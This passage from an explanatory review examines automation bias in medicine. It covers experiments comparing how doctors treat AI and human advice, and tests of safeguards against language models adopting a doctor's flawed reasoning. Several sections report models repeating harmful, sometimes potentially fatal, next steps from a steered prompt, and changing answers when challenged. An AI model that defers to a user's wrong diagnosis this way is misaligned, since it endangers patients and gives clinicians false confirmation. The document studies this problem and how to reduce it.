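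The claim can mean that doctors think more highly of a machine's advice than a colleague's, follow it more often, or ask fewer questions about it before deciding. Any of these can happen without the others. A doctor in a hurry may follow a tool they distrust, and a doctor who is sure of the answer may reject its advice without looking anything up. Most of the evidence is about how doctors rate advice and whether they follow it, and very little is about how much they question it.

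### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays to diagnose. 138 were radiologists, and the other 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays but have less training in how to read them. Each case came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but one group of physicians read that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from an experienced radiologist.

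Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly between the labels. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 38% better, whichever label they saw. So the radiologists apparently followed the AI about as often as a colleague, despite rating its advice lower. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought.

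Many physicians questioned neither source enough. Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases with wrong advice. Some would have missed those diagnoses anyway, but no group worked without advice, so the experiment can't show how many. It was also too small to exclude a modest effect of the label. Each physician received two wrong suggestions, which produced about 530 responses to wrong advice, divided between two labels and two kinds of physician. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the label's effect on accuracy came fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.08).

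*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) was a follow-up study with the same X-rays, in which 223 physicians received only correct advice. They were told that the advice came from either "CHEST-AI" or "Dr. S. Johnson", and the instructions described both as performing as well as experts. Half of the suggestions came with arrows pointing to the relevant area of the X-ray.

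This time physicians were more accurate with the AI label. But all the advice was right, so being accurate meant agreeing with it. The study therefore shows that physicians agreed more often with advice labeled as AI, but it can't show whether they would also have followed wrong advice more often. The difference was about 3 percentage points for radiologists and 4 for the other physicians, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers analyzed both groups together. It also seemed to come mostly from X-rays without arrows. For those, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of agreement, while the published estimates imply an increase of only about 20% for X-rays with arrows. That contrast could be due to chance.

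In the 2023 experiment, the ratings for the two labels differed by no more than 0.04 points within either group, so the results do not support the summary's claim that physicians rated AI advice more highly. The rating of AI advice did change between the two experiments. The table compares average ratings of correct advice without arrows.

| Supposed source | 2021, when some other advice was wrong | 2023, when all advice was right |
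|---|---|---|
| AI system | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Radiologist | 5.28 | 5.26 |

One explanation is that physicians who noticed a mistake held it against the AI but not against the radiologist. This would fit research on how people react to machine errors. But the two experiments tested different physicians about two years apart, so other differences between the samples could have contributed.

Radiologists in the 2023 experiment were also more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, by about 0.3 points out of seven. Gaube and colleagues think the radiologists may have assumed that an AI examines an X-ray differently from a person, which would make its agreement stronger confirmation of their diagnoses. That assumption could be reasonable for an image-recognition system, but it is a poor one for a language model when the prompt includes the doctor's own suspicion.

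Both experiments predate the use of language-model tools in clinics. The advice was a short block of text, and the physicians could not ask CHEST-AI or Dr. Johnson the reasons for it. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of the name attached to the advice, but they leave out most of what happens when a doctor consults a colleague.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) used real doctors' decisions instead of an invented radiologist's. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some cases the doctors saw what other doctors had prescribed, and in others they saw an AI's recommendation.

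Compared with doctors who saw neither, those who saw the AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by 90 ml an hour on average, and those who saw their peers' doses shifted it by 70 ml. Only the AI's effect was statistically significant. This does not by itself show that doctors defer more to AI, because the two effects may still not differ significantly from each other. The peers' doses were also genuine, so they differed in size from the AI's, and a doctor whose planned dose is already close to what colleagues prescribed has little reason to change it. Nagendran and colleagues warn that the two kinds of advice are not directly comparable.

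### An AI result and a familiar test

Family doctors in Denmark gave less weight to a result from an AI than to one from an equally accurate urine test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 of them in late 2025 for *AI adoption by human experts*. Each doctor read six vignettes about patients who might have a urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of a bacterial infection. The doctor then saw a positive or negative result and estimated the probability again.

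The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to see a result from either a dipstick (a test strip that family doctors use routinely) or a hypothetical AI tool that analyzed the patient's records. They told both groups that the result would be positive in 80% of patients with an infection and negative in 60% of patients without one. Since the stated accuracy was the same, Bayes' rule requires the same change in the estimate for both sources.

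The doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the gap came from doctors who largely ignored the AI. About 34% of the doctors who saw AI results barely changed their estimates in most of the vignettes, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

The table uses the published estimates to show what would happen, on average, to a doctor who starts by thinking an infection is as likely as not.

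| Result | Correct new estimate | After a dipstick | After the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

A negative result is more informative than a positive one here, because the test misses few infections but raises many false alarms. The doctors allowed for this with the dipstick, probably because medical training teaches them to use it to rule out infections. With the AI, they treated positive and negative results as about equally informative, so when a negative result pointed against antibiotics, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription if the result came from the AI rather than the dipstick.

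The "AI" label clearly did not make these doctors defer to the tool. But the experiment compared the AI tool with a test, not a colleague, and doctors had used that test for years, while the tool was new and imaginary. Some of the gap may therefore reflect unfamiliarity, which could fade with use. Doctors who ignored the tool tended to mention general scepticism or a lack of transparency, while those who used it tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. The tool was not a language model and gave no reasons for its results, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

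The doctors were sceptical of the tool but still didn't account for what its results were based on. In a second stage, every doctor saw an AI result and a dipstick result that pointed the same way. Some read on every screen that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. They still changed their estimates about as much as doctors who had read that the two results were independent. They double counted the evidence, as a doctor does when treating a steered reply as a second opinion, even though Huang and colleagues had told them about the overlap. The maker of a chatbot usually can't give doctors that information.

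### Ratings of answers from language models

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to current practice by studying five hospital physicians in Israel who asked about their own patients. In the first stage, the physicians put 25 treatment questions to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence themselves and rated the answers. In the second stage, they submitted 25 new questions and rated four answers to each without knowing the source of any answer. Three answers came from the same models, using prompts that researchers wrote, and the fourth came from a person who had searched the literature by hand.

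Physicians gave the models' answers a median rating of 4 out of 5 both when they knew the source and when they did not, so there is no sign that they rated an answer more highly because they knew it came from a model. When they did not know the source, they also gave the human answers an overall median of 4, but rated them significantly higher than the models' answers for reliability, clarity and new information.

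However, the two stages differed in more than whether the physicians knew the source. The questions were different, and in the first stage the physicians could ask up to ten about each problem until they were satisfied. Researchers judged 99% of the citations in the first stage relevant, compared with 86% in the second. The first-stage answers may therefore have been better, in which case equal ratings could hide a small prejudice against the models. With only five physicians, the result could also depend heavily on one or two people's habits.

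The physicians' ratings were unrelated to how accurate or relevant the citations were. Ben Shitrit and colleagues conclude that satisfaction may be a poor way to validate such tools. It is also a poor measure of whether physicians question an answer, since they can be satisfied with one without opening any of its sources.

People outside medicine seem to care more about whether advice sounds right than about who gives it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, participants found advice modestly more credible when it was attributed to a nurse than to an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. If doctors react the same way, the junior doctor would accept "muscle strain" fairly readily from either the model or the consultant, because it matches what the doctor already thought.

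### Questions, checks and conversation

Doctors can reject a machine's advice without investigating it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) observed 38 intensive care doctors treating simulated patients with sepsis in a mock ward. The doctors could examine a mannequin, read the chart and question a nurse played by a researcher. After choosing doses, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

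The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors. Those doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look back more at the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong.

This may have been sensible, because the doctors had just assessed the patient and the unsafe doses were extreme. They might have needed to look at the chart again to catch a subtler error. After half of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time. The doctors had already decided by then, so this doesn't show how they would have treated a colleague who advised them beforehand. Festor and colleagues had no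 comparison group in which another doctor recommended the same doses.

Consulting a colleague also differs from reading a recommendation labelled as a colleague's. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an article about the 2021 X-ray experiment, points out that physicians often ask a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves, and then discuss it. An automated system may offer less chance to discuss the case.

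The junior doctor can ask a chatbot why it favors a strain or what would change its answer, even at night, without waking anyone. But the doctor has to think of the questions, because a consultant is more likely than a chatbot to ask for a missing finding.

Consultants and models also respond differently to disagreement. A consultant who is told "No, it's muscular" can walk over and look at the tracing, but a model may just change its answer, as many did in the challenge experiments. So a doctor could ask a model more questions than they would ask a consultant and still be less likely to discover the mistake.

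### Reasons to expect more trust or less

Psychologists have suggested reasons why people might trust a machine more than a person, and reasons why they might trust it less. In their review of trust in people and in automation, Madhavan and Wiegmann discuss the idea that people expect machines to work perfectly but know that humans make mistakes. This expectation, which researchers call the perfect automation schema, would make people trust a machine more at first but lose trust in it faster after an error.

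Dietvorst and his co-authors linked algorithm aversion to seeing an algorithm make a mistake. Logg and her co-authors described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible if people start out willing to use an algorithm and judge it more harshly after seeing it fail.

*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had never used an automated aid tended to trust it, even when their own judgment was better. After some experience, they tended to underuse it, even when it performed better than they did. This underuse disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own.

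Doctors may rarely develop algorithm aversion, because it depends on seeing the model's error, and they often never learn what happened to a patient they sent home. An invented citation is much easier to notice than a missed heart attack. Doctors may therefore lose trust in a model over minor errors but keep trusting it after serious ones.

The perfect automation schema does not always hold, either. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) tested it with simulated loan decisions, X-rays and a chemical plant. Before each decision, participants saw a recommendation from an AI, a conventional decision-support program or a human expert. In the X-ray task, they rated their trust in the human at 83 out of 100 and in the AI at 66. In the X-ray and loan tasks, an obvious error did not reduce trust in the machines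 more than trust in the human.

Rieger and colleagues think their result may differ from earlier ones because they described the human adviser as an expert, a more realistic source of support than a novice. Their participants were apparently not doctors. In the loan task, though, much like the radiologists in the 2021 experiment, they trusted the human more but departed from all three advisers' recommendations by similar amounts.

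Social expectations could make doctors question a chatbot either less or more than a colleague. A doctor can accept a chatbot's answer without discussion and offend nobody, but a consultant may expect a junior doctor to present the case properly and explain their thinking, which gives the junior doctor a chance to notice mistakes. On the other hand, a junior doctor may fear looking ignorant or disrespectful if they ask a consultant "Are you sure?", but not if they ask a chatbot. A junior doctor might therefore question a model more than they would a consultant, and a consultant might question a model less than they would a junior colleague. None of the experiments with doctors compared an AI with both a senior and a junior human adviser.

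### How far the claim holds

Doctors' ratings of advice mostly contradict the claim that they question a machine less than a colleague. Doctors have rated machines' advice the same as other advice or lower, and Danish doctors gave an AI's result less weight than a familiar test. It is still unclear whether doctors follow wrong advice more often when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a colleague. The only experiment covered here that gave doctors identical wrong advice under both labels, machine and colleague, found no significant difference, but it could have missed a moderate one. No one has yet counted the questions doctors ask or the records they open when the same advice comes from a language model and from a colleague.

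The study protocol *Effects of interacting with a large language model* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2024) describes the planned experiment that comes closest to a direct comparison. In this randomized experiment, 158 fourth-year medical students in Berlin diagnose vignettes with help from either a language model or a human coach, with or without prior training. This would allow real interaction, which the X-ray experiments did not. But unless the coach and the model give the same replies, the groups could differ because of the quality of the help rather than how readily students question each source. Students may also defer to a human coach more than practising doctors would.

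A direct test would have doctors consult by text message and tell them, at random, that the other party is a language model, a doctor of their own rank or a senior specialist. The replies would come from the same source in every group, with the same errors planted in some of the cases. Doctors would need to be able to ask follow-up questions and open the patient's full record, which should not already be on the screen. A group without advice would show how many of the errors doctors make anyway.

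Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose doctors accept 40% of wrong suggestions from a colleague and 50% from a model. The researchers would need about 385 wrong suggestions under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each doctor saw four, that would take almost 100 doctors per label, and more if some doctors are consistently easier to mislead than others.

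The researchers could then measure the doctors' ratings, diagnoses and questions separately. For the patient with chest pain, they would record how much the doctor trusted the advice, whether the doctor ordered a troponin test, and whether the doctor opened last year's ECG before deciding. A text-message trial would still leave out the consultant who comes to the bedside, so a second comparison would need real consultations. Researchers would grade the advice so that they could compare cases in which it was equally good.

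## Which safeguards have been tested

Some safeguards try to improve the prompt. Clarifying questions have improved replies unevenly, and no trial has isolated the effect of prompt training. Telling the model to favor common causes could endanger a patient whose recent travel is relevant to the diagnosis. Other safeguards keep the case description the same but change how much weight the model gives to the doctor's opinion, how the tool produces its answer, or what the doctor does and sees before accepting it.

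### Telling the model that the doctor may be wrong

A prompt that contains "probably muscular" doesn't show how well founded the doctor's suspicion is. Lopez and colleagues tested two ways of adding that information, separately and together. In one, they put a statement that the doctor was not confident in this reasoning before the doctor's diagnoses and next steps. In the other, they used the hidden instructions to describe the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to omissions and errors.

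They ran these prompts on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using the same cases and the same expert and flawed reasoning as the main experiment.

Without a safeguard, GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis about 10 percentage points less often when given flawed reasoning. All three prompts eliminated that drop, as well as Gemini 3 Flash's drop of 2.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 70.5% to 67.3% without a safeguard, and the statement of uncertainty raised it to 73.0%. The models also kept their large gains from an expert's reasoning, so they did not simply disregard a doctor described as unsure or inexperienced.

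The prompts did less to move the right diagnosis to the top of the list. After flawed reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the right diagnosis first in 35.9% of runs, and in 43.0% when the doctor admitted uncertainty. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash improved little or not at all. For the patient with chest pain, such a prompt might put a heart attack back on the list but still leave muscle strain above it.

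The table shows how many of the doctor's harmful next steps appeared in the three models' replies. The columns headed "with" show the average across all three prompts.

| Potential harm | At least one run, without | At least one run, with | More than half the runs, without | More than half the runs, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
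| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The prompts removed most of the less dangerous steps but had a much weaker effect on the potentially fatal ones. GPT-5 was the model most resistant to the prompts. It repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without a safeguard, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one, depending on the prompt. There were only about 27 such steps, so the number repeated went from 11 to between 10 and 14. The apparent increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a reliable improvement either. GPT-5 may also have recommended some of these steps independently of the doctor, and a remark about the doctor's reliability would not stop that.

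The junior doctor could add the warning in a few seconds by writing "I suspect a muscle strain, but I'm not confident in that". But a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to write this. Lopez and colleagues suggest that tools should ask doctors how certain they are and add the answer to the prompt, but a confident doctor would presumably say "certain". A tool's maker could avoid this problem by adding the warning to every prompt. The results for expert reasoning suggest that this would do little harm.

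If a doctor includes a suspected diagnosis in the prompt with a warning, the model can still use it when the diagnosis is correct. Leaving it out is still safer for a doctor who wants an independent opinion.

A model that relies less on the doctor's reasoning will presumably disagree with the doctor more often, and it is unknown how many doctors would accept the correction.

### Keeping only the steps that recur

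Because a model's replies vary, a tool could send the same prompt many times and keep only what appears in most replies. Lopez and colleagues tested this by discarding every next step that appeared in 10 or fewer of their 20 runs per case. Across all 21 configurations, the share of potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% in at least one run to 5.3% after this filtering, and in 10 configurations no such steps remained.

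The vote also discards good advice. When the researchers applied the same rule to the helpful steps the expert had proposed, it kept 73.1% and discarded 20.5%. The rest apparently never appeared in the replies. Lopez and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile and recommend that hospitals use such voting as a standard safety layer.

The fall from 32.1% to 5.3% is probably larger than the benefit to a doctor would be, because a doctor without the vote reads one reply, not 20. The published figures imply that a single reply would contain any given potentially fatal step between about 4% and 19% of the time. The vote removes most of the danger at the upper end of that range and none at the lower end.

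Suppose a harmful step has a fixed chance of appearing in each reply, and the replies are otherwise independent. The table shows how often the step would appear in more than half of the replies and so pass a majority vote.

| Chance that one reply contains the step | Survives a vote of 5 replies | Survives a vote of 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | almost never |
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
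| 90% | 99% | almost always |

Voting removes errors that a model makes occasionally, but makes its usual errors slightly more likely to reach the doctor. Taking more samples strengthens both effects. This happens because all the replies come from the same model and prompt, so they are not independent opinions. If the junior doctor wrote "probably muscular" and left out last year's ECG, all 20 replies start from that suspicion and lack that ECG. If 18 of them recommend painkillers, their agreement mostly shows how consistently the model responds to that prompt.

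GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, for example, still repeated 29.6% and 33.3% of the potentially fatal steps after a majority vote across each model's runs, because they had repeated those steps in most runs. Hospitals that use the models most easily steered by doctors would therefore get the least protection from this vote. Lopez and colleagues did not test a vote among different models, which could remove errors that only one model makes, but not errors they all make.

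A majority vote can also suppress a warning. If 6 of the 20 replies recommend a troponin test and the other 14 don't mention it, the rule removes the one step that would have revealed the heart attack. A tool could apply different thresholds, for example by keeping any test for a dangerous condition that appears in even a few replies, but requiring a majority for advice to delay or discharge. It would need a reliable way to sort the steps by risk. In the experiment, clinicians had graded the harmful steps in advance, and a model looked for those steps in the replies. A tool in clinical use would have no such list and would have to determine when two differently worded recommendations are the same.

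Twenty replies also cost about 20 times as much as one. The tool can request them all at once, so the doctor doesn't have to wait 20 times as long. The doctor's effort doesn't change, which is an advantage over safeguards that depend on a busy person doing something extra.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the advice

A tool can require doctors to record their own diagnosis before it shows them any of the model's output. This should make it harder to accept the model's answer without thinking, and it gives doctors a record to compare with that answer. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions.

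In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 members of the public, rather than doctors, make decisions with an AI's help. They compared two ordinary ways of showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation with three forcing designs, which asked people to decide first, made them wait for the advice, or let them choose whether to see it. People followed wrong advice less often with the forcing designs. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and the forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

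That is a serious drawback for a tool that doctors are free to avoid. If a hospital's approved product requires a written diagnosis and ChatGPT doesn't, some doctors will use ChatGPT. Answering first did not slow down the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because they had to read the X-ray anyway. It might slow down a doctor who opens a chatbot because they have no diagnosis yet.

Committing to an answer first also makes doctors less likely to accept good advice, as it did among those radiologists, but they can still change their minds. All 46 physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues recorded an answer before seeing the tool's advice. After seeing it, 37 scored higher and only one scored lower. They also abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the tool contradicted, so committing first did not fully protect them. Because everyone answered first, the experiment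 can't show how they would have done otherwise.

Recording a diagnosis before consulting the model works best as a safeguard if the doctor keeps that diagnosis out of the prompt. For easily steered models, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own list of possible diagnoses before entering any of the doctor's reasoning. The doctor can still write down a diagnosis first, somewhere the model can't read it.

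### A traffic light beside the advice

Another safeguard warns the doctor when a particular answer looks doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a warning in a randomized trial with 72 doctors. The same Lahore group had shown in an earlier trial that trained doctors still follow planted errors. In the new trial, each doctor worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

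Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating of the recommendation for that case, and a colored light. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

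ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, which has the same title, describes how the light works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in a recommendation that GPT-5.1 generated. The tool averages the three ratings and compares the average with ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests. The light is red if the average is lower than that accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The usual safety warnings stay on the screen even when the light is green.

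Suppose ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 80%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 60%, the average is about 82% and the light is orange, even though one rating is much lower than the others. Three ratings of 99% would also produce an orange light. Only the number beside the light distinguishes the two cases, and a hurried doctor may look only at the color.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the warning made no difference in the three sound cases, it raised scores by about 15 points in the flawed ones. But it might also have made some doctors reject sound advice, which would mean that scores fell in the sound cases and rose by more than 15 points in the flawed ones. The gain of 7.6 points is roughly half the 14 points by which planted errors lowered the average score in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different doctors and different versions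 of ChatGPT.

### A nudge or a second opinion?

Qazi and colleagues call their warning a behavioral nudge. A nudge usually means changing how a choice is presented to steer people without limiting their options, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. Showing doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests works partly in this way. The figure is the same for every case, so it can make doctors more cautious in general, but they can't use it to identify which recommendation is wrong.

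The traffic light can give the doctor new evidence about the case if the ratings are reliable. A red light means that, on average, three models doubt the answer, so seeing it is more like asking two more colleagues than being nudged. The doctors without the light had less information, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that they paid less attention.

The distinction affects what a hospital should buy. If the warning works by making doctors stop and think, a simple reminder might work almost as well, although the word "Verify" made no difference to the students in Skitka's experiment. If it works by identifying errors, the benefit depends on how well the rating models detect them, and a hospital would have to check this for its own tool. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it had only two groups. To do that, researchers could add one group that sees only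 the stated accuracy and another that sees the same colors randomly assigned to the cases.

The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the models to detect. The researchers put flaws into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating text that differed from what it would normally have written. GPT-5.1 may well rate its own mistakes highly, and models trained on similar text may do the same. Averaging the ratings reduces the influence of one badly calibrated model but can't correct an error that all the models share. Models can also misjudge their own answers, as in the radiology cases of Geduk and colleagues.

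Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in practice. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, a red light means an 80% chance of an error. If the tool is wrong in only 5% of consultations, the light turns red in 23% of them, and only about one in six of those red lights marks an error. Doctors who keep checking and finding nothing wrong may learn to ignore the light, but a trial of six cases in 75 minutes is too short for that to happen.

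### When the signal is wrong

In the same invented example, the light also fails to turn red for one wrong recommendation in five. This mistake is more dangerous, because a doctor who sees no red light may check less than one who has no light at all.

There is no direct evidence yet on how doctors respond to a falsely reassuring light, but the citations tested by Chanda and colleagues are a useful comparison. The physicians rated whether each source supported the tool's answer, and the researchers used the majority rating for the 192 questions that three physicians had rated. The tool was right more often when at least one source appeared to support its answer (92.9% of questions) than when none did (65.8%).

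The published rates imply that the tool got 24 of the 192 questions wrong and that 11 of those wrong answers appeared to have a supporting source. These were the errors that physicians found hard to resist. The questions with misleading sources may have been harder, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

A traffic light could do the same. It might help doctors catch the errors that the rating models notice but make them more likely to accept the errors the models miss, and the average score would still improve. The three models rate the recommendation on the facts in the prompt, so they can't take last year's ECG into account if it isn't there. An orange light beside "muscle strain" would therefore be a poor reason for the junior doctor not to open the ECG.

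A trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco, is designed to test whether showing a range of uncertainty around an estimate changes the effect of misleading AI advice. It randomly varies whether participants see the range and whether the advice is misleading. The researchers calculated that 100 participants would be enough to detect the main effect of each factor, but testing whether one factor changes the effect of the other usually takes more.

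### What European and American rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or disregard that output. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

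Awareness is a modest aim, since training did not stop Skitka's students or the doctors in Lahore from following wrong advice. Makers can go further under the article, for example by having doctors commit to a diagnosis first, but it doesn't require any of the safeguards described here.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Those products included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act, so the later date probably applies to diagnostic tools.

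In the United States, the main question is whether a tool counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate. Congress exempted some software for supporting clinical decisions in 2016, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for that exemption. The guidance is not legally binding.

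One condition excludes software that analyzes medical images or signals such as an ECG, so a tool that analyzes the tracing is a device. If the junior doctor instead types that the tracing shows slight changes, the tool is handling ordinary medical information.

Another condition is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers describe the data and methods behind the tool, report how they validated it, and have it flag missing or unexpected patient information. A tool that flagged such information well might alert the junior doctor that nobody had entered a troponin result.

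The guidance also notes that automation bias increases when doctors have to act urgently. Software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't qualify for the exemption, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A tool made specifically for chest pain in emergency departments, for example, would probably count as a device.

The FDA is more lenient towards general diagnostic support. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that suggests a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values if a professional reviews the output. The software may even present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". That judgment would be in doubt in the chest pain case, because a model steered towards a muscle strain may rate a heart attack as improbable.

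Both sets of rules also depend on what the maker intends the software to do. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis may fall outside them, even if doctors use it that way every day.

Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance requires makers to measure how often doctors accept the tool's wrong advice or reject its right advice. The FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such a test could show that doctors can find and understand the reasons for a recommendation, but not that busy doctors look at those reasons. The AI Act does require makers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, but a model that is very accurate alone can still repeat a doctor's mistake.

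Neither text requires a test of content steering. Such a test would be fairly cheap because it needs no doctors. A maker could run the same vignettes with and without a wrong suspicion in the prompt, as Lopez and colleagues did, and publish the difference. Measuring how often doctors accept wrong advice would cost more because it requires doctors, planted errors and a comparison group that works without the tool.
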